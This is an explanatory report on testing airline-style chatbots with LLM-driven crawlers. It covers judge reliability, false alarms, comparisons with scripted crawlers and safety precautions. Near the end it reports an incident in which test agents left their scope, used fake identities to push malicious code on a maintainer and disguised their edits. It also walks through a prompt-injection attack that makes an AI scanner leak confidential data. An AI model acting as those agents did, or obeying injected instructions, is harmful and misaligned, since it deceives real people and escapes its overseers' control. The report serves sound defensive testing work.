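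The follow-up version also rewards messages that differ from earlier failures and regularly replaces its least successful tests with new ones. The better of its two variants matched random testing's 78% but found fewer failures than the original. On BMW's navigation system, it found 147 on average, compared with 196 for the original and about 125 for random testing. On BMW's car-control prototype, with two of the three models, no form of guided search did significantly better than random testing.

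Finally, the search can count a polite reply as a success. When Kour and colleagues showed a judge only the attacker's goal and the last turn of the conversation, it gave high harm scores to endings in which the user thanked the assistant and the assistant acknowledged the thanks. An error like this at the end of a test adds one false alarm to the report. During a search, it can also make the crawler stop too early or abandon a promising approach for one that only looked successful.

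## How does the crawler decide that a reply is a failure?

A scanner for ordinary websites can often prove that it has found a flaw. It submits a short piece of harmless code to a search box, and if the browser runs the code, the site is vulnerable. A chatbot's reply doesn't provide this kind of proof, because the same words can be right or wrong depending on the circumstances. The reply "I've cancelled your Chicago flight" from the airline's chatbot is a failure if the fare forbids cancellation, correct if the airline has waived that rule because of a storm, and false if nothing was cancelled.

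Software testers use the term "oracle" for whatever they use to judge whether an output is right. Clerissi and Micucci call the automatic creation of oracles a key challenge in chatbot testing, since only crashes are trivial to detect. An airline's own testers can look up the policy and the booking, but an outsider has only the trace and whatever rules the airline publishes.

### Matching text and comparing replies

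An exact-match rule works well when the tester knows a piece of text that should never appear. For example, the tester can open two accounts with the airline, give one an invented street address, and ask for that address while logged in to the other. If the address appears in a reply, the chatbot has disclosed it, and nobody has to interpret the reply. But the rule would miss a reply that reveals only the town, and the tester can't use a list of forbidden phrases to check whether a fare allowed a cancellation.

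Metamorphic testing compares replies with each other instead of with a correct answer. The tester might ask what it costs to cancel the Boston flight, using different wording in each of two fresh sessions. If the chatbot gives two different fees, at least one is wrong. *MORTAR* (2024) applies this to conversations of several turns, which is harder because changing an earlier turn can change the right answer to a later one. For example, if the tester removes the turn where the customer gives a reason for cancelling, a different outcome may be correct.

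Consistency checks also miss any mistake that the chatbot makes every time. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared such checks with labelled answers on language tasks. In about 10% of the groups of related inputs, the original answer was wrong and the check flagged an inconsistency. In about 27%, it was wrong but the check passed, so the checks caught only about 10 of every 37 wrong answers. In a further 11% of groups, the check flagged an inconsistency although the original answer was right, probably because the model got a rephrased version wrong.

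*ReliabilityBench* (2026) checks whether two versions of a task leave the system in the same final state, such as the same meeting in a calendar, instead of comparing wording. The airline could run this check on its booking database, but an outsider couldn't.

### A judge with stated criteria

AgentEval's judge is a language model that compares the whole trace with the pass and fail criteria written for that test. It can also return "inconclusive". Without that option, a conversation that never tested the intended behaviour could count as a pass. In the test where the customer insists on cancelling the Chicago flight, for example, the judge should return "inconclusive" if the conversation never reached the refusal.

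The criteria narrow the judge's task, but they can be wrong. AgentEval derives them from what the agent said during exploration. The same model, MiMo-v2.6-pro, writes the tests, plays the customer and judges the result, so if it misunderstands a fare rule when writing a test, it may well repeat the mistake when judging.

A tester can at least make the verdicts easy to check. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the judge has to cite text from the chatbot's last reply and explain its verdict in one or two sentences. For the airline, the judge should also cite earlier turns, because "I have cancelled your flight" is a failure only if no confirmation came before it.

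Judges also make mistakes when they have the full policy. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) generated 318 customer-service conversations for airlines, healthcare and insurance, made the agent break specific rules at known turns, and gave the judges the correct rules. On the airline conversations, GPT-5 flagged 81% of the turns that broke a rule, GPT-4o 51% and GPT-4o-mini 20%. GPT-5 got both the rule and the verdict right at every turn in only 47% of the conversations, which averaged about 15 turns.

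Yang and colleagues made the test hard on purpose by favouring violations that another model had missed. They found that a small model trained on 1,400 of their examples did better than the leading general-purpose models. Black-box judging is still harder than this test, because the judge doesn't have the rules.

### How well did AgentEval's judge do?

Lin and colleagues checked AgentEval's verdicts with the same model that had measured its tests' coverage. This auditor had access to the agent's source code, policy, database and tool calls. Over five repetitions on four agents, the judge and the auditor both found the agent at fault in 150 runs, 69 of them functional tests and 81 boundary tests. The researchers confirmed 86 of these faults by hand, 43 of each kind. The auditor was therefore wrong, or at least unconvincing, in the other 64 runs, despite its access to the source code.

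The published false-alarm rates, which range from 1% to 7% depending on the agent and the kind of test, are based on the auditor's labels, not the manual check. Based on the published averages, the auditor seems to have rejected about 35 failure verdicts on boundary tests. If the 38 boundary runs that people didn't confirm were also false alarms, the average rate for boundary tests would rise from a little over 4% to about 9%.

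The rates also cover only tests that the auditor considered valid. It threw out 2% to 13% of the tests on average, depending on the agent and the kind of test, for example because they contradicted the policy or assumed a booking that didn't exist. A tester without access to the database would have run those tests too and had to deal with the results.

These agents had few real faults, so Lin and colleagues also planted some, as the studies of scripted tests did. They edited single replies in finished traces to give a wrong value or skip a check, then gave the traces to the judge. Separately, they altered one rule in an agent's instructions or made one of its tools return or write wrong data, then ran the generated tests again.

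| Where the researchers planted the fault | Caught, on average | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In a finished trace | 74.3 of 89 | 83% |
| In the agent's instructions | 28.0 of 32 | 88% |
| In one of the agent's tools | 17.0 of 29 | 59% |

The top row measures the judge alone, while the other two also depend on whether the generated tests triggered the fault. All three figures are probably higher than a tester should expect in practice, because the researchers designed every fault to be visible in the conversation and relevant to a test's criteria. They also ran only the tests related to the fault on the altered agents.

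### Why faulty tools escape

The tool faults were hardest to catch in the retail agent, where the tests found an average of 3.4 out of 8. One reason, according to Lin and colleagues, is that the agent often ignored the wrong value and inferred the right one from the conversation. In the airline's case, a faulty tool might report a ticket price of $24 after the chatbot had already listed the booking at $240. If the chatbot keeps using $240, the conversation is correct and the judge passes it.

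At other times the agent noticed something was wrong and transferred the customer to a human, as its policy required. The judge returned "inconclusive" because the conversation ended before it reached the behaviour being tested. The agent handled the fault sensibly in both cases, but the developer would still want to know about the broken tool.

A chat trace doesn't reveal a silent database error. If the chatbot says it has refunded $240 but the refund tool records $24, the trace is identical to one from a working tool, so even a perfect judge would pass it. A tester can expose the error by opening a new session and asking how much the airline refunded, if the chatbot then looks up the stored amount. Otherwise, someone has to check the bank statement.

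### Why most reports can be false

A judge that is right most of the time can still produce mostly false reports if real faults are rare. Suppose 50 tests of the airline's chatbot include 2 that would expose a real fault. The judge detects 83% of faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of correct conversations:

- True reports: 2 × 0.83 ≈ 1.7
- False reports: 48 × 0.05 = 2.4

Only about 41% of the reports describe real faults. If there were 10 real faults among the 50 tests, the same judge would produce 8.3 true reports and 2.0 false ones, so 81% would describe real faults. The share therefore depends on how many faults the chatbot has as well as on the judge, and it falls as the developers fix them.

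Two faults in 50 tests is realistic, because the 43 confirmed boundary runs come to about two per agent in each repetition, from at most 50 tests. The auditor supported 81 failure verdicts on valid boundary tests and rejected roughly 35, which makes about 116 in total. People confirmed 43 of these, or 37%, which is close to the result of the calculation.

### Asking for a second opinion

A judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so judging every flagged trace again removes fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were random. With random errors at a rate of 5%, two judgements would leave 48 × 0.05² = 0.12 false reports. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine recent models as judges on cases chosen to be uncertain. When the researchers repeated a question or altered it without adding information, the judges changed only 2% to 9% of their verdicts on average.

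Arguing with the judge usually changes more verdicts. Repeated scripted objections changed between 2% and 71% of verdicts, averaged over the nine judges, depending on the task and the type of objection. The scripted objection that changed the most verdicts overall was a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. Where correct labels existed, verdicts that changed under pressure mostly went from right to wrong, so a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check a report.

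Different models on a panel can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised safety judges with human labels on replies from four models under five kinds of attack. When all the other judges got a reply wrong, the remaining judge usually did too. For three of the judges, accuracy on such replies was 17% to 30%, compared with 51% to 59% overall. On some kinds of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

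The overall figures look poor, since guessing would give 50%, but people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so most of the obvious refusals were missing. Of the 6,642 flagged replies, people rated 1,437 as harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) These results are more informative about the flagged replies a tester would have to read than about how often judges are wrong in general.

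A panel can still help decide which traces a person should read first. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of a panel's majority was the best single-shot signal of which verdicts would change under pressure. A split vote is a good reason to read a trace, though a unanimous vote does not prove that there is a fault.

### Judging attacks and long conversations

Judges of safety tests often mistake a careful refusal for a failure. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge's verdicts with people's on 500 replies from models that take audio input. The judge missed 3 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then added harmless related text, such as an explanation of the danger. Customer-service chatbots constantly give replies with this structure, such as "I can't cancel this fare, but here is how cancellations normally work." That reply is correct, but it contains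 most of the words of an incorrect one.

A judge's reliability also depends on which model it is judging. *MultiBreak* (2026) tested attacks over several turns and compared the verdicts of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, with those of people. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.83 on replies from Llama 3.1-8B but only 0.12 on replies from Qwen3-8B, even though the judge and the people agreed on 79% of the Qwen3-8B replies. If most replies are harmful, a judge that labels nearly everything harmful will often agree with people even if it can't distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones. For Qwen3-8B and one other model, two other judges gave attack success rates about 30% apart.

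A judge's performance can also depend on which turn contains the failure. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges' performance on spoken dialogues differed greatly depending on whether the unsafe turn came early or late. Those judges processed audio or transcripts of up to ten turns, so the effect may differ in size in text chat. A tester can check for this effect by planting the same fault at turn 2 and turn 6 of otherwise similar traces.

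Frontier models seem to agree on obvious cases. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), three of them scored attacks on each other from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and all three recognised each of the four successful attacks. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was hard (1) or soft (2). That makes little difference to a final report, but it could mislead an attack search, which uses such scores to decide what to try next. The study had only 15 conversations, too few to show whether a model scores its own replies more leniently. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, lists such self-preference among the known biases of judges, along with preferences for certain styles, longer answers and answers in a certain position.

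Judges may also apply their own standard of safety instead of the one they are given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 13 models tested seldom changed their evaluation when the context or definition of safety supplied to them differed from their prior standard. If the same holds for business rules, a judge could flag an airline for letting customers cancel within a day without confirmation, even when the criteria allow it.

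A judge's average scores can be close to people's. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests safety in multi-turn conversations with images, a judge gave GPT-4.1 average safety scores of 2.77 and 3.01 on two kinds of conversation, and people gave it 2.81 and 3.00. Individual verdicts can still differ, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Matching averages are good enough for comparing two chatbots, but a developer who receives a bug report needs that particular verdict to be right.

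### How many times to run a test

The same test can pass in one session and fail in the next. If a failure has probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that occurs in 5% of conversations has a 5% chance of appearing in a single run and a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs.

The same formula applies to false alarms. If the judge raises a false alarm in 5% of correct conversations, independently each time, 20 runs of a faultless chatbot also have a 64% chance of producing at least one report. Attack searches that stop at the first flagged reply have this problem. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In the paper's main example, correcting for the judge's false positives moved this attack from the highest success rate of those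 compared to the lowest. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at one.

When no run fails, the tester can still put an upper bound on the failure rate, p. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which n runs would all be clean 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n. The bound is about 15% after 20 clean runs and about 1% after 300. At the 22 seconds per turn that Jarin and colleagues' crawler needed, 300 six-turn conversations would take 11 hours.

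This bound assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects 83% of them, the bound becomes 3/(0.83n), or 1.2% after 300 clean runs. The bound also applies only to that test and that version of the chatbot.

### What a useful report contains

A report about the Chicago flight should give the developer enough to check each of these sources of error:

| Part of the report | Example for the Chicago flight | What it helps to rule out |
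|---|---|---|
| Full trace | All the messages and replies, with the judge's criteria and the reply it objected to | A misread reply or a bad criterion |
| Fresh-session replay | The same messages in a new session, with a booking in the same condition | Leftover memory, or a passing fault in the crawler or network |
| Repeat rate | Cancelled in 3 of the 16 sessions that reached the refusal, out of 20 started | A one-off |
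| Human confirmation | A person compared the trace with the published fare rules | A mistake that the judge would make again |

If the replay goes differently from the original conversation, the crawler can adapt its messages to pursue the same goal, but the report should count those runs separately. It should also give the number of failures and runs, not just a percentage. Three failures in 16 runs is 19%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 46%.

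Some failures come from the test set-up. Clerissi and Micucci saw timeout errors in Rasa chatbots that occurred only when Botium was talking to them. In their planned comparison, they will run each test five times on the same version and inspect inconsistent results by hand. People will decide whether a failed test shows a real fault and meet to settle disagreements.

An outsider can't always finish the last step. If the airline doesn't publish its fare rules, a person reading the trace can confirm that the chatbot refused to cancel the flight and then cancelled it, but can't tell whether the refusal or the cancellation was right. The report should then describe the contradiction and leave the airline to check the booking.

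## Does an LLM-driven crawler find more than a scripted one?

An LLM-driven crawler probably finds more of the failures that take several turns to reach than a scripted one does, but no published study seems to have tested this fairly on a chatbot. Researchers have compared LLM-driven methods with each other, attacked bare models, or tested other kinds of software, such as ordinary websites. Their results still help predict where each kind of crawler will do well.

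### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a tester runs a Botium-style script and an LLM-driven crawler against the airline's chatbot to see which finds more. The result means little unless the test meets these conditions:

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The same chatbot, with the same bookings at the start of every session | One crawler gets an easier version, or finds that the other has already cancelled the flight |
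| An equal budget of messages, time and money | One crawler wins because it had more chances |
| The same judge | One crawler wins because its judge raises more false alarms |
| Confirmed, distinct failures as the result | One missing confirmation counts ten times because ten conversations exposed it |
| Several repetitions | One lucky run decides the result |

An equal budget is hard to define, because measuring it in messages, time or money favours different crawlers. A script has its messages ready and costs almost nothing to run, but a person may have spent days writing it. An LLM-driven crawler needs less preparation, but every message it writes costs money. A good study would report all three measures and include the cost of people's working time.

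Existing chatbot experiments meet only some of these conditions. In Kour and colleagues' study, a fixed complaint did worse than messages written by a model when both had five messages and the same judge. But the targets were bare models, and the study reported an average harm score instead of a count of failures. SpecOps beat scripts on a real chat page, but a language model had written those scripts without trying them out, and each method devised its own tests.

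*ProbeLLM* (2026) compares a tool that adapts its questions with existing benchmarks, whose questions are fixed. The tool found more groups of similar failures. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources, few groups contained failures from both. This experiment also tested models. Benchmarks exist to score models, so they weren't designed to find as many kinds of failure as possible.

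*AgenTest* (2026), which tests whether agents follow business rules, accounts for differences between judges by reporting how many failures each method's judge flagged and how many of these failures human reviewers then confirmed. But in its default tests, 492 of 579 checks (85%) use tool calls and stored data, which an outsider testing the airline's chatbot couldn't see.

Clerissi and Micucci's planned comparison of TRACER with four other tools may come closest to answering this question. They will examine separately whether the generated tests run, how much of the possible conversation they explore, and how reliably the tools recognise a failure. But the 45 chatbots in that study don't use a language model to write their replies.

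### Four ways to write boundary tests

AgentEval, the tool that maps an agent's behaviour as a workflow graph, provides the most detailed comparison on realistic customer-service agents. Lin and colleagues tried four ways of writing AgentEval's boundary tests, five times each on all four simulated agents. In every version, a language model wrote the tests, played the customer and judged the result, so the comparison has no scripted baseline.

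The versions differed in what the model received when it wrote the tests. The table shows the sum of the four agents' averages. A confirmed fault is a test run in which a person agreed that the agent had made a mistake.

| How the model writes the tests | Distinct boundaries | Confirmed faults per repetition |
|---|---|---|
| For chosen nodes of the workflow graph | 169.8 | 8.6 |
| For turns picked at random from the exploratory sessions | 127.0 | 7.8 |
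| From the sessions alone | 149.8 | 6.4 |
| From the sessions and a text summary of the graph | 150.8 | 4.2 |

On every agent, the graph-guided version covered the most boundaries and random turns covered the fewest. Random turns still came second on confirmed faults, and on the airline and banking agents they led to slightly more than the graph did.

These differences are uncertain because the results varied a lot between repetitions. On the airline agent, for example, random turns found 2.4 faults on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the standard error of the overall gap of 0.8 between the graph-guided version and random turns at about 1.7, so chance could easily explain that gap. The gap of 4.4 between the graph-guided version and the text summary has a standard error of about 1.5 and is more likely to be real. But with six pairs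 to compare, one large gap could still be due to chance.

The graph clearly helped spread the tests out, but there is little evidence that it helped find more faults than picking turns at random. A boundary counts as covered once a test has tried it, so if the agent's faults are concentrated at a few confirmation steps, tests at thirty other boundaries will raise coverage without finding any faults.

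Random turns may have done so well because they produced many near-repeats, which help catch intermittent faults. Depending on the agent, 21% to 43% of their valid tests tested a boundary that another test already covered, compared with 5% to 19% for the graph-guided version.

Duplicates could also have inflated the fault count. Lin and colleagues don't report how many distinct faults each version found, and counting only those could change the ranking.

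### What the tests cost

The graph-guided tests had the following average costs, including exploration, writing the tests, running them and judging the results:

| Agent | Calls to a language model | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,342 | 9.8 million | 0.86 hours |
| Retail | 1,113 | 6.5 million | 0.60 hours |
| Telecom | 1,166 | 9.9 million | 0.97 hours |
| Banking | 2,058 | 76.4 million | 1.80 hours |

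Tokens are the pieces of text that model companies usually charge for. The figures include calls made by the agent under test, which an outsider wouldn't pay for. Calls in the banking tests used about 37,000 tokens on average, five times as many as in the airline tests, probably because the banking agent searches a large collection of documents. On each agent, the four versions took about the same time, within nine minutes of each other, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

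AdaT² (Lin et al.) notes that a tool uses model calls to write, run and judge each test. A scripted crawler doesn't need calls to write and send messages, but it still needs them to judge the test unless exact text matching is enough.

### What happened on ordinary websites

Security researchers have compared scripted and LLM-driven crawlers more directly on ordinary web applications than on chatbots. They mostly looked for cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser.

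In *YURASCANNER*, Stafeev, Recktenwald and colleagues (2025) describe a scanner in which a language model lists tasks that a website seems to offer, such as adding a product, and then chooses the clicks for each task. They compared it with Black Widow, whose crawler picks its next action at random from those available. Each scanner had four hours for each of 20 applications. Both used the same attack module, which reports a flaw only if its injected code runs, so the reported flaws were reliable.

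YuraScanner found 12 XSS flaws and Black Widow found 3, two of which YuraScanner also found. One of the flaws YuraScanner found was in a form for creating coupons. To trigger it, the scanner had to click through four links and buttons, fill in the form and save it.

However, Black Widow found more forms than YuraScanner (1,130 versus 971) on the ten applications where the researchers measured coverage. Only 339 forms were found by both, so a tester who ran just one scanner would have missed many of the forms the other found.

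All 13 flaws were in three of the 20 applications, so a few badly written pages could have accounted for the difference in flaws found. YuraScanner completed 667 of its 1,818 valid tasks on ten applications, reached the last step of another 448 and failed 703. The most common problem was that something the task needed didn't exist yet, such as a product to edit in an empty shop. A chat crawler would have the same problem if it tried to cancel a flight for a customer with no bookings.

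### A model that only fills in forms

In a later study, *SpiderSapien*, Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) got better results by giving the model less to do. They compared their scanner with six others, including YuraScanner, on nine web applications for eight hours each. On average, SpiderSapien ran at least 46% more of the applications' server code than any other scanner. It found 32 XSS flaws in seven applications, while the other six together found 29 in three. Olsson and colleagues consider 26 of the 32 exploitable because a user could use them to gain extra privileges.

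SpiderSapien uses a language model almost only for forms. The model suggests values, identifies the right submit button and flags forms that could change the login details. Ordinary code does the rest. It finds clickable elements partly by checking whether the mouse pointer changes over them, and it prioritises those that are new and currently visible.

To separate these effects, the researchers removed one part at a time:

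| Version | XSS flaws | Applications with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Complete scanner | 32 | 7 |
| Without the model | 28 | 4 |
| Without the new way of finding clickable elements | 27 | 3 |

Adding the model increased code coverage by 42% on average, and adding the new way of finding elements increased it by 32%. The model increased coverage by less than 4% in three of the nine applications, but more than doubled it in Kanboard, a project management tool. Without the model, the scanner couldn't fill in Kanboard's forms well enough to create a project or a task, so it never reached the pages behind them. An identity check can stop a chat crawler in the same way.

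The flaw counts changed less than the coverage did, and part of that change may be due to chance. The scanner found 32 flaws in seven applications with the model and 28 in four without it. When Olsson and colleagues ran the complete scanner again, it found 31 flaws in six applications. In one of them, the project manager Leantime, it found nine flaws instead of two because it happened to fill in a particular form earlier. The difference in flaw counts is therefore weak evidence that the model helps, although the increase from four applications to seven is more convincing.

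YuraScanner, which lets a model choose every action, did worse overall than SpiderSapien even though both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its designers had picked GPT-4 after comparing four models, so the switch to Gemini may have put it at a disadvantage. Olsson and colleagues suggest it also did worse because it lists its tasks only once, after a brief look at the site. In HotCRP, a system for managing conference papers, nobody can write a review until somebody has submitted a paper, so reviewing wasn't on the list. AgentEval avoids this problem by choosing a new objective after each session.

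Using the model sparingly also kept SpiderSapien cheap. Its model calls for all nine applications, 72 hours of scanning in total, cost about $19.

A language model can also explore a website to help a human tester. In *CrawLLMentor*, Romandini, Capacci and Montanari use one to describe each page and its controls. Their tool then maps the site and marks the risky parts, such as a login form or a request containing a customer's ID. The aim is to find faults in business rules, such as a shop confirming an order without payment. Romandini and colleagues demonstrated the tool on several sites, including two public test sites, but didn't compare it with a scripted crawler or count the faults it helped to find.

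### Random keys can beat a language model

Which method finds more can depend on the budget. *Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (Peng, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2026) compared random input with four language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 197 text-terminal programs operated mainly from the keyboard, such as file managers. Each run lasted ten minutes, and the researchers counted crashes after removing false reports, which made up most of the 1,033 crashes originally recorded.

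| Method | Median steps per run | Runs with a real crash | Real crashes per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random input | 253 | 15.2% | 0.19 |
| A model chooses each action | 12 | 8.1% | 2.41 |
| The same, with start-up settings and files that a model worked out | 13 | 9.0% | 2.57 |
| The same, following scenarios that a model wrote from the source code | 6 | 4.1% | 1.42 |

Random input did better when measured by time because it didn't have to wait for a model. Per 1,000 steps, the models in the second and third rows found about 13 times as many crashes as random input. That figure exaggerates how well the models chose their actions. Half of the crashes took no more than five steps to reach, so random input spent most of its steps on programs whose easy crashes it had already had a chance to find. Within the first 12 steps, 5.3% and 6.4% of those models' runs had found a crash, about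 twice the 3.0% for random runs.

The methods also found different crashes. Fifteen programs crashed only under a model and ten only under random input. One chat program crashed after the model had completed its login procedure, a step that random keys are unlikely to complete. The comparison favours the models because they had twelve combinations of model and method, while random input had only one configuration.

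Code coverage again predicted faults poorly. Random input reached 28.4% of the code lines and the basic model-guided method reached 26.4%, although their crash rates differed by a factor of almost two. Peng and colleagues point out that a crash ends the session, which limits how much code the session can cover.

Random input would lose most of its speed advantage in a chat window, because every crawler has to wait for the chatbot to reply. At the 22 seconds per turn that Jarin and colleagues' crawler needed, a script could send about 27 messages in ten minutes, and a crawler whose model took three extra seconds per message could still send 24. Random letters would also get mostly fallback replies. The comparison at equal length is therefore probably more useful for chatbots than the one at equal time, which suggests that a model's choices could be worth the extra seconds.

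### Which failures each crawler should find

The table gives predictions for the airline's chatbot, based on how the two methods work and on results from other software. Nobody seems to have measured them on chatbots.

| Failure | Better method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A known fault returns after an update | Script | It can resend the messages that exposed the fault before |
| The chatbot gives a wrong baggage fee | Script | The tester knows the right answer and can ask in many ways |
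| The chatbot gives in when a customer disputes a refusal | Language model | The next message has to respond to the chatbot's reason |
| A function that the tester didn't know about skips a check | Language model | The crawler has to discover the function and answer its questions |
| A tool records the wrong refund, but the reply looks normal | Neither | The fault doesn't appear in the conversation |

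Scripts can test for some faults once somebody has found them. In AgentEval's tests, a customer asked the telecom agent to resume a suspended line, and the agent did so despite an overdue bill of $425. A tester who knows the policy and has a suitable test account can write a script to check for this fault.

Other faults are still awkward to detect with a script. The airline agent quoted $25 for changing a flight and then charged $83 after the customer had agreed. A script would have to extract both prices from sentences whose wording may change, then compare them. A judge that reads the whole conversation can do this more easily.

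A script is also better for reproducing rare failures, which can take hundreds of attempts, if the tester already knows the messages to send. Having a model write new messages for each attempt would cost more, and the changes in wording would make it harder to tell how often the original conversation fails.

### Explore once, then replay

A tester can use a language model to find failures and a script to check for them later. Developers call the second kind of check a regression test, because it shows whether an update has broken something that used to work. For the airline's chatbot, the process could look like this:

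1. The model explores the chatbot and writes tests, as AgentEval does.
2. A judge flags possible failures, and a person confirms them.
3. The tester removes any messages that aren't needed to trigger the failure.
4. The tester saves the remaining messages with the customer number, the state of the bookings and the pass criteria.
5. After every update, a script restores the bookings and sends the messages, several times if the replies vary.
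6. The model explores again when the airline adds a function.

If the chatbot first refuses to cancel the Chicago flight but the model then gets it to do so, the saved test might consist of the request, the choice of flight and the one complaint that worked. Fifty such three-turn tests would take 55 minutes at 22 seconds per turn, or just over four and a half hours if the script ran each one five times.

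The tester should also save ordinary tasks that worked, such as cancelling the Boston flight, because an update can break those too. Rerunning them would show whether a repair had made the chatbot refuse every cancellation.

Lin and colleagues also propose reusing AgentEval's tests after each update, but they keep a language model as the customer. The tests can then handle a new question that would stop a fixed script. But the model may phrase the complaint differently the next time, so a test could pass because the fault is gone or because the new wording was less persuasive.

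A tester could run the fixed messages first and call the model only when the chatbot gives an unexpected reply. The script would mark that run as inconclusive, the model would look for another way to reach the same point in the conversation, and a person would approve the new messages before the script used them.

Peng and colleagues suggest a different combination for terminal programs, in which a model gets through the login or the first form and fast random input then takes over. In a chat window, a model could find the messages that lead to the refusal, and a script could then try a prepared list of complaints. Each complaint would need its own session, so twenty complaints after a two-turn opening would take 60 messages, or 22 minutes.

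Scripted tests also become less informative once the developers have seen them. An instruction such as "never cancel a flight because the customer mentions a funeral" might make the chatbot pass the saved test but still let a customer cancel with a story about a wedding. After a repair, the tester should rerun the original messages and have the model write new versions of the same complaint.

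## What can go wrong when the crawler runs on a live service?

Lin and colleagues' airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking too early during a test, but the booking was invented. On a live website, the same test could cancel a real customer's trip. Running on a live website can also harm the crawler, and a website that detects the crawler can spoil the results.

### Harm to the service

A crawler that looks for broken rules can do damage when it succeeds. To find out whether the airline's chatbot will cancel the Chicago flight when the fare rules forbid it, the crawler has to ask for the cancellation, and the chatbot may really cancel the flight. Sessions that look harmless can have side effects too. AgentEval's warm-up completes two ordinary tasks, which on a live site could mean a real order or refund. Complaints can open support tickets, and a chatbot that can't handle a request may transfer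 the conversation to an employee, who then spends time helping a simulated customer.

The crawler's messages also cost the site's owner money. Sending hundreds of them to a small shop's chatbot could use up the owner's quota with the model provider. Exhausted quotas had stopped 13 of the chatbots Kaya and colleagues visited from replying.

If the chatbot reveals another customer's address, the test has found a serious fault but also made the leak worse. The address is now in the crawler's trace, and the crawler may have sent it to the companies whose models play the customer and judge the conversation.

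| Precaution | For the airline's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Test accounts | The airline creates invented customers with their own bookings, and the crawler uses only those |
| Sandboxed tools | The cancellation tool changes a copy of the booking database and sends no emails or payments |
| Limits | The program caps the messages per hour, the messages in total and the money it can spend |
| Stop rules | The program ends the session if a human joins, a stranger's details appear or the chatbot asks for a payment |

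The airline's own testers can take all four precautions, but a sandboxed copy of the cancellation tool may not have the same faults as the real one. An outsider can't replace the tools, so they have to choose safer tests. For example, they can test for leaked data with two accounts of their own, but shouldn't try a stranger's customer number.

### A test agent that left its scope

These precautions only work if the crawler can't get around them. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, disclosed that some of its test agents had acted against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents were supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 test runs with seven models, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet.

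| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which later agents found and used, so the runs weren't fully independent.

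The agents could reach the internet without breaking out of a sandbox, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. AISI had also disabled the model companies' filters against cyberattacks, and hadn't specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible within the rules, but agents also went outside their permitted scope in runs with the correct instructions. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

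A chat crawler usually has an easier task and fewer tools, so 10 runs in 122 isn't an estimate of how often one would misbehave. But it does keep pursuing a goal after repeated refusals. If the airline's chatbot won't cancel the flight, a browser agent might register another account or fill in the complaints form. Even a crawler that can only send chat messages could deceive a real person if the chatbot transfers it to an employee during an invented story about a funeral.

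Telling the crawler about its limits isn't enough. Anthropic has described four incidents in which a prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had given it access. *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports how the models reacted in the first three. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 worked out that it was on the live internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped, but later than Anthropic would have liked.

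Asking the model whether an action is harmful doesn't solve the problem either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

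The agents' activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring didn't raise an alert until 28 July. AISI is therefore adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. For a chat crawler, the equivalent network control is a rule that allows connections only to the airline's website and the model's API. Ordinary code should count the messages and apply the stop rules, so that the rules hold whatever the model outputs.

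### Instructions hidden in what the crawler reads

Everything the chatbot writes goes into the crawler's language model, and a browser agent's model also reads the rest of the page. A prompt injection can therefore affect the crawler as well as the chatbot. PortSwigger's *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities* explains how an attacker could use one to steal data through a website scanner:

1. The attacker posts a product review that contains instructions.
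2. The scanner, which is logged in with more access than the attacker, reads a page that only administrators can open.
3. The scanner also reads the review, and its model treats the instructions as part of its task.
4. The scanner posts the confidential data in a public form or comment, where the attacker can read it.

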